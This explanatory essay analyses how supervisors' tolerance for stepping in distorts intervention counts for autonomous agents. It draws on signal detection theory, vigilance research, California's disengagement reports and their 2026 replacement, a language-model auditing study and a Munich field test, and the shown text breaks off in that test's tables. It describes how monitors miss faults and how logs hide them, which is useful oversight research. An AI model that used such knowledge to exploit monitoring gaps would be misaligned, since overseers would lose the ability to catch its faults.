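# How supervisors' thresholds for stepping in distort the record of autonomous agents

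## What an intervention count measures

Many autonomous systems work under a supervisor, a person who watches them and can overrule them. For example, a safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving car under test, and a programmer watches a coding agent edit files and can halt it between steps. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor stops, corrects or overrides the agent. Companies and researchers count interventions per mile, per hour or per action, partly because the software already logs when control changes hands. They tend to treat this intervention rate as a fact about the agent.

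An intervention count also depends on the supervisor. Two people watching the same car on the same road will not step in at the same moments, because each has a different tolerance threshold, the level of perceived trouble at which that person acts. An agent with a nervous supervisor can therefore have a worse record than an agent that performs worse but has a relaxed supervisor.

### An ordinary takeover

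Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance, which controls speed and steering while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. They excluded planned turns, lane changes, stops at lights and clips with unclear context, which left 6,206 takeovers. In a typical case of the kind they describe, the car is following another vehicle and the gap starts to shrink. Often no alarm sounds. The driver decides that the system is reacting too late and presses the brake.

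In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act just before the assistance system switched off. The conflict usually continued after the handover. When the driver braked, the average time-to-collision (how long the two vehicles would take to meet at their current speeds) kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

Researchers can partly measure what the driver responds to in such a case. Wang and Zhou computed looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining distance, and compared it with the looming that a fitted model of human braking would have produced from the same starting point one second earlier. Each extra 0.01 per second of looming above that human reference went with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second. But in more than 1,500 episodes in the same sample, the gap was closing and the driver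 left the system on for as long as the researchers followed the episode, up to three seconds. Their full statistical model scored 0.765 at separating moments that led to a takeover from moments that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the physical scene explains a fair part of when people step in. Much of the rest is unexplained, and differences in what drivers will tolerate are an obvious possible explanation.

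### Two uses of the record

Intervention records are best known for their use as evidence of competence. Waymo (2017), the self-driving company that grew out of Google's car project, cited a fall in safety-related disengagements from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles between 2015 and 2016 as "marked improvement". A disengagement is an intervention or system fault that ends a vehicle's autonomous mode. Two years later, Waymo (2019) wrote that a lower rate shows its cars "getting better at recognizing and handling a wide variety of driving situations". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator at all, because safety on a test drive also depends on how quickly and correctly the human driver reacts, and the driver's ability changes over time along with the software.

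Interventions also serve as training data, especially in robotics. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several methods that use them. One, Sirius, treats a human takeover both as an example of what the robot should have done and as a sign of how far the human trusted it. Another, RLIF, turns the onset of an intervention into a negative reward, so a supervisor who takes over early penalizes motions that would have succeeded, while a tolerant one leaves motions that were going wrong unpenalized. *Q-OIL* (2026), an analysis of real users working with robot arms, found that people step in when progress stalls and that their corrections are often suboptimal.

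### The signal detection model

Signal detection theory is a standard way in psychology to separate a watcher's skill from their caution. It began in studies of perception, where a listener had to say whether a faint tone was present, and researchers have since applied it to lie detection, industrial inspection and many other tasks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to AI oversight, dividing the supervisor's job into monitoring and intervention and treating monitoring as a signal detection task.

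The model divides the agent's work into episodes, which are either harmless, meaning that the agent would have handled them safely, or contain a real fault. The supervisor forms a noisy impression of how much trouble there is in each episode, and so can mistake either kind for the other. Across harmless episodes, perceived trouble follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Across real faults, it follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a higher mean, d′. The supervisor steps in whenever perceived trouble exceeds a threshold, c.

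The distance d′ is the supervisor's sensitivity, or how well they tell real faults from harmless behaviour. At d′ = 0, the two look identical and the supervisor can only guess when to step in. The threshold c depends on policy or temperament, and a supervisor can raise or lower it without changing d′.

An intervention in a real fault is a hit, and a real fault that the supervisor lets pass is a miss. An intervention in a harmless episode is an unneeded intervention, which the theory's own vocabulary calls a false alarm. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, the probability of an unneeded intervention in a harmless episode is 1 − Φ(c), and the probability of a hit in a faulty one is 1 − Φ(c − d′). With N₀ harmless episodes and N₁ real faults, the expected number of interventions is

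N₀(1 − Φ(c)) + N₁(1 − Φ(c − d′)).

This sum depends on the agent's quality through N₁, the number of faults, and N₀, the remainder, and on the supervisor through c, the threshold for stepping in, and d′, the ability to tell faults from non-faults. A log that records only the total gives one equation in three unknowns (N₁, c and d′).

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) works through a case with sensitivity d′ = 2 and threshold c = −0.5, in which the observer reacts to 93.32% of real signals and to 30.85% of cases where nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Only greater sensitivity can raise the first while lowering the second.

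Anyone who knows the two rates can run the calculation backwards. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, in which H is the hit rate, FA the false-alarm rate and z the inverse of Φ:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA), and c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)).

In these formulas, c is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. Subtracting half of d′ from a threshold measured from the harmless mean, as in the sum above, gives c, so 0.5 becomes −0.5 when d′ is 2. A bigger practical problem is that computing H and FA requires knowing whether the fault was real in every episode, which an ordinary intervention log doesn't record.

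The model also depends on assumptions that may fail. Sensitivity and threshold separate cleanly only if both distributions are normal and have equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption "particularly suspect". They add that testing it requires graded ratings from the watcher rather than yes-or-no responses, which are all an intervention log contains. Driving is also continuous, so an analyst has to decide where one episode ends and the next begins. Any exact correction based on the model therefore deserves some suspicion, though the raw count still confounds skill and caution whatever the shape of the distributions.

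### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two agents each go through 1,000 episodes. Agent A commits 20 real faults and Agent B commits 40. The two supervisors have the same sensitivity (d′ = 2), but the cautious one steps in above a threshold of c = 0.5 and the tolerant one above c = 2.

| Agent | Supervisor | Unneeded interventions | Hits | Logged interventions | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
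| A (20 faults) | Cautious | 302 | 19 | 321 | 1 |
| A (20 faults) | Tolerant | 22 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| B (40 faults) | Cautious | 296 | 37 | 334 | 3 |
| B (40 faults) | Tolerant | 22 | 20 | 42 | 20 |

(The entries are expected values, rounded separately.)

The number of interventions recorded for Agent A falls from 321 to 32 when the tolerant supervisor replaces the cautious one, although the agent has not changed. If the cautious supervisor watches Agent A and the tolerant one watches Agent B, the logs contain 321 interventions for A and 42 for B. Agent B then looks nearly eight times as good as Agent A, even though it has twice as many faults.

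Agent A has 49 harmless episodes for every fault, so even a modest rate of unneeded interventions produces far more of them than needed ones. Of the 321 interventions, 302 were unneeded. Under the cautious supervisor, doubling the faults would raise the total by only 4%, and an agent with no faults would still log about 309 interventions. As an agent improves, its count depends more on the supervisor, because there are fewer real faults to catch.

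The last column of the table shows how many faults each supervisor let through, which no intervention log records. The cautious supervisor has the higher intervention count but lets one fault through, while the tolerant supervisor lets through ten, or twenty with Agent B. A company that rewarded low intervention counts would therefore be rewarding missed faults.

A change in the supervisor's threshold can also produce a trend. If Agent A's supervisor moves from c = 0.5 to c = 1.5, the count drops fourfold, from 321 to about 79, even though the agent hasn't changed. Waymo's rate also fell fourfold, from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles. This match is not evidence that Waymo's drivers grew more tolerant, and the software very probably did improve between 2015 and 2016, but the rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

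Thresholds do shift in this way without a change in sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov cite jury research in which the wording of the judge's instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Using language models as supervisors allows a cleaner demonstration, because an experimenter can show them the same work repeatedly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Half the recommendations were correct and half broke one criterion, and the models could always see the evidence of the violation. The researchers varied how much detail the recommending assistant appeared to give about its own checking, and whether each review named the restaurant it described.

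The five models consistently caught between 99.3% and 100% of the planted errors. As the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. If it caught essentially every error, its overall rejection rate rose from about 79% to 98%, even though the quality of the work stayed the same. Two of the five models barely changed, so the size of the shift depends heavily on the supervisor.

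### Silence in the log

A low intervention count may mean that the agent behaved well, but the count will also be low if the supervisor has a high threshold for stepping in, cannot recognise the faults, or has stopped looking.

Poor sensitivity is easy to overlook because the supervisor may be working hard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their detection of defects varied widely. In the worked example, halving d′ to 1 improves Agent A's record because the tolerant supervisor misses more problems. Hits fall from ten to three, which lowers the intervention count from 32 to about 25.

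Inattention differs from a high threshold because the supervisor never decides whether to step in. A supervisor with a high threshold notices some trouble and decides to let it go, but during a lapse of attention even a glaring fault gets no response. Suppose the cautious supervisor from the example attends to only one episode in ten and applies the usual threshold to that one. Agent A's log then contains about 32 interventions, the same total as under the tolerant supervisor who watched everything, but the inattentive supervisor misses eighteen faults instead of ten.

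Vigilance researchers have spent decades trying to separate these causes. They study the vigilance decrement, the decline in detections when people watch for rare events over long periods. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter threshold and Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. A later meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them. Critics replied that many of the tasks were too easy to produce false alarms.

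Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a loss of sensitivity should lower hits and raise false alarms, whereas a higher threshold lowers both. If false alarms are already close to zero, they have no room to fall, and the two causes look the same in the data.

Lapses in attention also make the record harder to interpret. Klein and Feltmate point out that a stretch without any responses would be hard to distinguish from a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity, and the formulas support this. Suppose the cautious supervisor, with d′ = 2 and c = 0.5, looks away for half of all episodes. The hit rate falls to 46.7% and the false-alarm rate to 15.4%. An analyst who fed these rates into the formulas would conclude that sensitivity had dropped to 0.93 and that the threshold, measured from the harmless mean, had doubled to about 1.0, although neither had changed.

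More elaborate designs can better separate lapses from a high threshold. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied the strength of the signal, because lapses make people miss strong signals as readily as weak ones, while a high threshold makes them miss mainly weak ones. Among 99 young adults, they found that thresholds became stricter, sensitivity fell and lapses increased over the course of the task. A reanalysis of data from 553 people on another task, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, found changes in threshold and lapses. According to Klein and Feltmate, it found evidence of lapses where the data had appeared to show a loss of sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attribute the decrement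 to changes in threshold rather than a loss of sensitivity.

The shift towards a stricter threshold is the most consistent finding in this literature, and loss of sensitivity is the most contested. The experimenters knew which events were real signals, chose their strength and could repeat the task at will, but they still disagree about why people report fewer signals. A fleet operator with a list of takeover times has much less information to explain why a supervisor didn't step in. The remedy depends on the cause. A supervisor whose threshold has risen needs different instructions, one who misses faults needs training or better displays, and one whose mind wanders needs shorter shifts.

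### The outcome that an intervention hides

Even a perfectly attentive supervisor leaves a gap in the record. In one rapid approach that Wang and Zhou plot, the car's factory system kept its speed almost constant through much of the approach and began to slow only late, and then the driver braked sharply. The system's own late braking might have been enough, but the log can't show whether it would have been, because the driver intervened.

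Every intervention removes the outcome that would show whether it was needed, so needed and unneeded interventions look the same in the log. When the supervisor lets the agent carry on, the outcome does occur, but somebody still has to notice it. That is easy with a collision but can take months with a defect in working code. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when the outcome is visible only for the cases that a decision-maker let through.

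An analyst can try a replay, which uses logs or simulation to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Google did this for 69 occasions when its test drivers had taken control for safety reasons, and according to Fortune (2016), the simulator indicated that the car would have made contact with another object in 13 of them. Some of the other 56 interventions may also have been needed. Consumer Watchdog quotes Google as admitting that behaviour in these cases, such as faulty perception of traffic lights, could lead to contact in other settings. Whether the drivers were right 13 times or many more therefore depends on what counts as a fault. In the model, a broader definition moves episodes from N₀ to N₁ after the fact, which changes the supervisor's apparent skill.

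### Reporting rules as a second threshold

After a supervisor intervenes, at least one more decision about what to count shapes the published figure. The commentary *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* notes that companies typically tell safety drivers to disengage if they have any doubts, and that what qualifies as a doubt varies by driver and company. Google then ran the disengagements through its simulator and counted as real incidents only those that would have led to contact, a much higher threshold than the drivers used. Waymo's rates for 2015 and 2016 were also filtered, covering only "safety-related" disengagements, and California's legal definition of a disengagement is narrower than the everyday sense of the word.

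Some filtering happens in the vehicle, before anyone reviews the data. Wang and Zhou observe that braking commonly disengages the assistance, while pressing the accelerator may end it on one car and only override it briefly on another. A count of disengagements would therefore include the press in the first car and omit it in the second. Their selection rules then removed 10,240 of the 16,446 takeovers. The exclusions were reasonable, since taking over to turn left is not evidence against the system, but a raw count from the same cars would have been more than two and a half times as high as the filtered one.

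A reporting rule can make very different supervisors look alike. If reviewers went through the cautious supervisor's 321 interventions with Agent A, kept every hit and discarded 95% of the unneeded ones, about 34 would remain, close to the 32 that the tolerant supervisor logged without review. The two test drives would then look equally safe, even though the cautious supervisor left one real fault uncorrected and the tolerant supervisor left ten. A stricter or looser reporting rule would not reveal those ten faults, because it can only sort interventions that took place.

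## California's disengagement reports

From 2014 to 2026, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how often those cars dropped out of autonomous mode. The DMV published the figures every year, and the press ranked companies by them. The insurance news site Claims Journal (2020) called the reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public.

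The scheme grew out of a 2012 state law that allowed testing on public roads. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV issued rules for cars with a test driver in 2014 and finalised rules for driverless cars in 2018. At the peak, 58 companies held a permit to test with a driver. Each had to file a report by 1 January covering the twelve months to the end of November, with each car's monthly autonomous miles and a plain-language account of what caused the disengagements. In February 2021 the DMV suspended the permit of Kaizr, which had tested on public roads without submitting a report, according to The Robot Report.

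### The legal definition

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted switching off autonomous mode as a disengagement when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when "the safe operation ..." the test driver to disengage the system and take immediate manual control. For a car without a driver, it counted as a disengagement when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required someone to deactivate the technology.

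Several of these words leave room for judgement. A failure counts only if somebody or something detects it. A company could cite "immediate" as grounds for leaving out a takeover that the driver made without hurry. "Requires" is the hardest word to apply, because it depends on what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. The section sets no distance, speed or time to collision at which a takeover becomes necessary. One company could in good faith take "safe operation" to mean avoiding a collision, while another could take it to mean keeping a comfortable gap from a cyclist.

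The DMV had meant its definition of a disengagement to be narrow. Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016) quotes the agency as saying it did not want manufacturers "reporting each common or routine disengagement". But the agency let the companies decide what was routine. The *Final Statement of Reasons* for the DMV's driverless-testing rules includes a public comment urging the agency to give manufacturers more direction, so that their reports would be more specific and consistent.

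### From the wheel to the published table

Suppose one of Waymo's test cars drifts towards a cyclist in Mountain View in 2016, and the driver takes the wheel. Waymo trained its drivers to take over if they had any doubt about safety, and also to make the ride more comfortable or to smooth the flow of traffic. At a company that told its drivers to wait until a collision looked likely, the same drift might not have led to a takeover, and there would have been no disengagement to record.

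When a driver takes over, the car's computer records the events before the takeover and flags them for review. Engineers read the log alongside the driver's comments and replay the incident in a simulator to decide whether it had "safety significance". If the simulated car passes a cyclist with room to spare, for example, the company can class the takeover as routine and leave it out of its report. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode "many thousands" of times a year, and the company reported 124 disengagements for 2016. Most of the unreported ones were probably uncontroversial, but an outsider can't tell how many were close calls that the reviewers considered acceptable.

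Waymo also sorts the handovers to the driver that its software initiates, and it did not count many of them as failures, such as those that occurred when the software detected a minor anomaly.

Companies do not have to report some takeovers, however dangerous they are. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists the exclusions: private roads, other states, simulation, driver-assistance systems below Level 3, and cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. This last exemption mattered more as robotaxis spread. According to the State Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while all companies together logged about 9 million test miles in the last reporting year.

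If the takeover involving the cyclist is reported, Waymo still has to choose a cause for it. The company attributed 51 of its 124 disengagements in 2016 to a "software discrepancy", 30 to an unwanted manoeuvre, 20 to a perception discrepancy, 10 to a recklessly behaving road user and 6 to a wrong prediction of what others would do. Weather, roadworks, emergency vehicles and debris accounted for the remaining 7. The choice can shift blame between the software and the cyclist, since the same swerve could be recorded as an unwanted manoeuvre or as a reaction to a reckless cyclist. Companies did not have to state which driver took over, what instructions that driver had, or how many takeovers the reviewers had discarded.

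### The published figures

The table gives some of the resulting rates. Each reporting year ends in November, and the 2015 figure covers two extra months.

| Company | Year | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (later Waymo) | 2015 | 0.80 | 1,244 |
| Waymo | 2016 | 0.20 | 5,128 |
| Waymo | 2018 | 0.09 | 11,017 |
| Waymo | 2019 | 0.076 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 2019 | 0.082 | about 12,200 |
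| Zoox | 2019 | about 0.6 | about 1,700 |
| Apple | 2019 | about 8.5 | about 118 |
| Cruise | 2020 | 0.035 | 28,520 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 0.052 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 0.016 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 1.55 | 646 |

In *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, Hawkins presented the 2019 figures for Waymo and Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, side by side. The gap between them is too small to mean much. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Waymo had 153 cars and 268 drivers that year and covered 1.45 million miles, which works out at about 110 disengagements. Chance alone can easily move a count of that size by ten, and about nine more would have brought Waymo level with Cruise. At least 158 of the drivers had no reportable disengagement all year, so even a regulator who knew the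 drivers' names could have learned little from the reports about who was strict and who was tolerant.

The last report covers December 2024 to November 2025, when cars drove more than 9 million test miles, about 4.2 million of them without a driver. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) lists about 4.5 million test miles for the year before, 0.55 million of them driverless.

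Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, tallied the latest figures for three companies. Nuro reported 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, Waymo 174 in 3.35 million and Zoox 20 in 1.21 million. Zoox went 94 times as far between disengagements as Nuro. Differences in supervisors' caution could in principle produce a gap that wide. In the signal detection model, thresholds about two standard deviations apart would be enough if nearly all the takeovers were unneeded. Nuro's software may well have been worse, but the ratio doesn't measure how much worse.

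Zoox's figure is also imprecise, because it comes from only 20 events. If disengagements occur independently at a steady rate, a 95% interval runs from about one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000. The whole interval is still better than Waymo's rate, but the two companies may have driven on different streets and classified their takeovers differently. The DMV warns in its release that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

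### Objections and incentives

Some of the strongest criticism of the reports came from companies with good figures. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, called it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial service. A year later, The Detroit News reported, another Cruise executive wrote that the company was proud of its improved rate. Waymo (2019) wrote that the reports help the state understand how well a self-driving car is doing its job. But *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, quotes a tweet in which Waymo said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. These reversals suggest that the companies valued the numbers partly as publicity, though the objections may still be correct.

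Templeton, in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things and some disengagements matter more than others. Driver caution adds to the problem. According to *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, an article by the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, drivers initiated more than 80% of the disengagements reported from 2014 to 2019, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. Google's first report had almost the opposite proportions. Consumer Watchdog notes that 272 of the report's 341 disengagements were technology failures and that drivers initiated the other 69. Google's review of its drivers' takeovers probably explains part of that difference.

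Companies also test on different routes and in different conditions. One that circles quiet streets in good weather can report a better rate than a competitor that tests on crowded streets in heavy rain, though the competitor learns more. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* notes that in the early years companies used their permits for different purposes, and only Waymo and Cruise had large, general-purpose programmes.

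The same article quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, who wanted to know whether Waymo's cars could have handled some of their own failures by pulling over. A car that parks itself safely after a fault is a better product than one that hands control to a human, but a count of handovers doesn't show whether the car could have parked itself safely.

The most serious objection is that companies had an incentive to suppress takeovers, because the state published their disengagement rates and investors and journalists could read them. Reviewers could class borderline takeovers as routine, which would mislead the public without making the test drives more dangerous. But managers could also encourage drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would put people at risk.

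If a test car starts to roll through a stop sign at an empty junction at night, a driver who has heard at every staff meeting that the annual disengagement figure matters might not intervene, because there is nobody to hit. The company then has one fewer disengagement, and its engineers may never hear about the fault. Praise for drivers with few takeovers would be enough to cause this, without any order from a manager. Improving safety can also make the figure worse, since a company that retrains its drivers to act sooner will see its disengagement rate rise.

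In its 2016 report, Waymo describes disengagements as a natural part of testing and says its objective "is not to minimize disengagements". No one can tell from the published counts whether any company is trying to minimize them.

### The case for keeping the numbers

These objections apply most strongly to comparisons between companies. Within one company, driver training, route choice and reviewers' habits usually change more slowly, so a trend can be more informative than a ranking. Zoox went from about 1,700 miles per disengagement in 2019 to more than 60,000 in 2025. Only a drastic change in policy would produce a 36-fold increase without any progress in the software.

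Trends within a single company can also mislead. Cruise's rate fell from over 500 disengagements per thousand miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016, as IEEE Spectrum reported. But its cars drove less than five miles in that first month, so two or three disengagements would have produced the starting figure. Waymo's rate rose from 0.033 per thousand miles in 2020 to 0.126 in 2021, which the company attributed to introducing a new vehicle. If the rate measured only quality, this rise would mean that Waymo's technology had become nearly four times worse in a year.

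The details in the reports were often more useful than the headline rate. Waymo's 2016 report, for example, breaks down a fourfold fall in the company's disengagement rate. Disengagements after a detected technology failure fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles, while those in which a driver took over for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13.

More tolerant drivers cannot explain most of the improvement, since about 95% of it came from handovers that the car initiated. Waymo says these handovers mostly followed communication faults between the main and backup systems, odd sensor readings, or anomalies in functions such as steering and braking, so the improvement was not mainly in driving judgement either. Waymo also set the software's thresholds for these alarms, and changing them would have changed the rate too. The fall in driver takeovers, the category that most closely reflects human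 judgement of the car's behaviour, is based on 69 events in one period and about 80 in the other, and is small enough to be chance.

An outsider could work this out only because the state had made the company publish. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also used California's reports, to make a first classification of the causes of disengagements. Favarò and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, studied the data because the handover itself is safety-critical, since the driver has to regain control safely and in time. From the 2020 reports on, the DMV also disclosed who had initiated each disengagement. The Robot Report warned that self-reported numbers may be inaccurate but considered them the best information available without a standard way to evaluate the cars.

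### The rules adopted in April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV abolished disengagement reports as part of a wider revision of its regulations, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the revision, the DMV agreed with the industry's objections to the old metric, which were that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons and that other measures are more directly connected with safety.

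The statement describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the legal text covered only detected failures and takeovers that safe operation required. The DMV had originally defended that wording as a way to exclude routine takeovers. If precautionary takeovers filled the reports anyway, as DEKRA's figures suggest, many companies must have applied the definition more broadly than it was written. A clearer definition might have fixed part of the problem without abolishing the count.

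The final text, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, starts the new reporting duties 120 days after the regulations take effect. It gives no calendar date, but counting from 28 April, the duties would start on 26 August 2026. Companies must then report monthly instead of yearly and must keep reporting their autonomous miles. The table summarises the three new measures of how a car performs.

| Measure | Testing covered | What triggers a report | Human judgement that remains |
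|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | With a driver | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction | The driver's decision to act and the company's diagnosis |
| Immobilisation | Driverless | A car stops in a travel lane and needs retrieval or a human to drive it | The decision to retrieve or drive the car |
| Hard braking | Both | The system brakes beyond fixed physical limits | None in a driverless car, but a test driver can act first |

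Companies that carry the public under a deployment permit will also have to report system failures and immobilisations, according to the State Assembly's paper. This closes a large gap in the old scheme, which did not cover commercial service. Crash reporting now applies to every type of permit too.

A **system failure**, formally a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", is a malfunction in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. The definition also includes degraded performance. Companies must report all such failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can no longer omit one because a replay ended without a crash.

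The supervisor's threshold still matters, because the rule covers only failures that led a test driver to take over. The rule should keep most unneeded interventions out of the count, but it can't add the failures that drivers missed.

It also leaves the company to decide whether the driver was responding to a malfunction. This is easy when a sensor fails. But if every component works as designed and the car still pulls out in front of a lorry, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned, while the DMV could reply that the car's performance was degraded. Waymo's 30 "unwanted manoeuvres" in 2016 would have raised the same question, and companies' answers to it will greatly affect the new figures.

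**Immobilisations** can be recorded without a test driver. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and must be retrieved or driven by a human, in person or remotely. Companies must report how long the car stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Before this requirement, the DMV learned of these incidents only from social media and the news, according to the State Assembly's paper.

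A car standing in a traffic lane is easier to verify than a driver's unease, but the number of immobilisations recorded still depends on when the company sends someone to move the car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and eventually completed their trips. A car that starts moving again by itself after ten minutes may not count as an immobilisation, while one that a worker drives away after five minutes does. A company that waits longer before sending someone could therefore report fewer immobilisations even though its cars block the road for longer.

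A company must report a hard-braking event if its system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration due to gravity) for at least half a second and the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). A computer can apply these limits to the logs without asking anyone whether the situation felt dangerous.

Of the three measures, the braking count depends least on the supervisor, and in driverless testing it does not depend on one at all. A test driver on board still has some influence, because the rule counts braking by the automated system. A cautious driver who brakes early prevents the hard braking by the system that a more tolerant driver would have allowed. The braking count can therefore make a company with cautious drivers look better, whereas the disengagement count made it look worse.

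Hard braking is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because it is good driving when a child is in the way but can cause a rear-end collision when nothing is there. The DMV limited the rule to roads with a posted limit of 35 miles per hour or more, partly to avoid collecting harmless manoeuvres, so sudden stops on slower streets go uncounted. But companies must report what kind of object the system perceived, including "no recognized object", along with its distance and closing speed. Analysts can use these details to estimate how urgent the situation was, which the old disengagement reports rarely allowed.

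From 1 July 2026, the revision also lets police officers issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an autonomous car break a traffic law. This adds observers whom the company doesn't employ, but the number of notices will still depend on where officers patrol and what they choose to overlook. The State Assembly's paper points out that the notices carry no specified penalty.

### What disappears with the old count

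The new measures record much less about what worried the people in the driver's seat. A driver may take over because the car follows too closely, hesitates at junctions or leaves cyclists little room, even when there is no malfunction, immobilised car or hard braking. Such takeovers reflect the driver's tolerance, but they can also be the earliest sign of poor driving, before it causes anything an instrument would register. Without the old reports, the public loses the part of this evidence that companies chose to disclose. It also loses the breakdown of disengagements by who initiated them, which made it possible to interpret the fall in Waymo's rate.

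The change also breaks the historical series. The last disengagement report ends in November 2025, and the new reporting duties begin nine months later if the 120 days run from adoption. No published period has both counts, so analysts can't work out how many of the old disengagements would have qualified as system failures. A year of overlap would have shown this for each company, and roughly how far caution had inflated the old rates.

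The DMV can now demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a system failure, including the distances to other road users and the system's braking and steering commands. The agency could use those data to check for itself whether a takeover was necessary, but only in cases the company had already classed as failures.

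## Replaying takeovers to see whether they were needed

Engineers with a car's recordings can try to work out what the car would have done if the supervisor had waited, either by reading the logs or by simulating the seconds after the takeover. Both methods can remove some of the effect of a cautious supervisor, but they also require new judgements.

### The Munich field test

For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) tested a Volkswagen van running an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source self-driving software package. The team, from the Technical University of Munich, made 26 rides over four days in September 2025 on a suburban route with city streets, a rural road and a stretch of highway. The van drove 236 km autonomously. A safety driver sat at the wheel, and a remote operator could also take control.

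The team counted every unplanned takeover that changed the van's steering or speed, a broader definition than California's. There were 30, or 0.127 per km. An expert annotator then reviewed the recordings, including the software's perception and planning outputs, and put each takeover in one of five classes.

| Class | Definition | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | Without the takeover, an accident was highly probable | 3 to 13 |
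| Precautionary (recoverable) | The driver perceived a threat and the system was misbehaving, but it would probably have recovered | 0 to 10 |
| Regulatory violation | The takeover only prevented a breach of traffic law, with no immediate danger | 3 |
| Operational deadlock | The van had stopped safely but could not plan a way to continue | 8 |
| False positive | The driver acted from discomfort or caution while the system was within safe and legal bounds | 6 |

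At least three takeovers were critical. In two of them, the software lost its connection to the van during a steering manoeuvre, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. In the third, the van's estimate of its position drifted by about two metres on the highway. The regulatory violations involved red lights that the software misread. Six of the deadlocks happened behind vehicles parked in the lane.

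In eight of the remaining ten takeovers, the software lost track of an object that was still there. In the other two, another vehicle hid oncoming traffic until it was too late for the van to react properly. The paper's text does not divide these ten between the critical and precautionary classes, so the table gives ranges.

The six false positives were unneeded interventions. Five came as the van approached an object it had already detected, and one came at the stop line of a traffic light. Seegert and colleagues attribute them to the driver's lack of trust in the system.

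The driver had some reason to distrust the software. In one of the eight tracking failures, it lost track of a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate towards the bus. A driver can't always tell whether the software will handle an approach correctly. Waiting until the software had clearly failed would have avoided the five unneeded interventions, but delayed the response to the bus. An intervention that was unneeded in hindsight can therefore still have been sensible at the time.

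### How much the rate changes

Removing the six false positives lowers the rate by a fifth. A stricter definition of a fault lowers it much further.

| What counts | Takeovers | Per km |
|---|---|---|
| All disengagements | 30 | 0.127 |
| Without false positives | 24 | 0.102 |
| Without false positives or deadlocks | 16 | 0.068 |
| Critical safety failures only | 3 to 13 | 0.013 to 0.055 |

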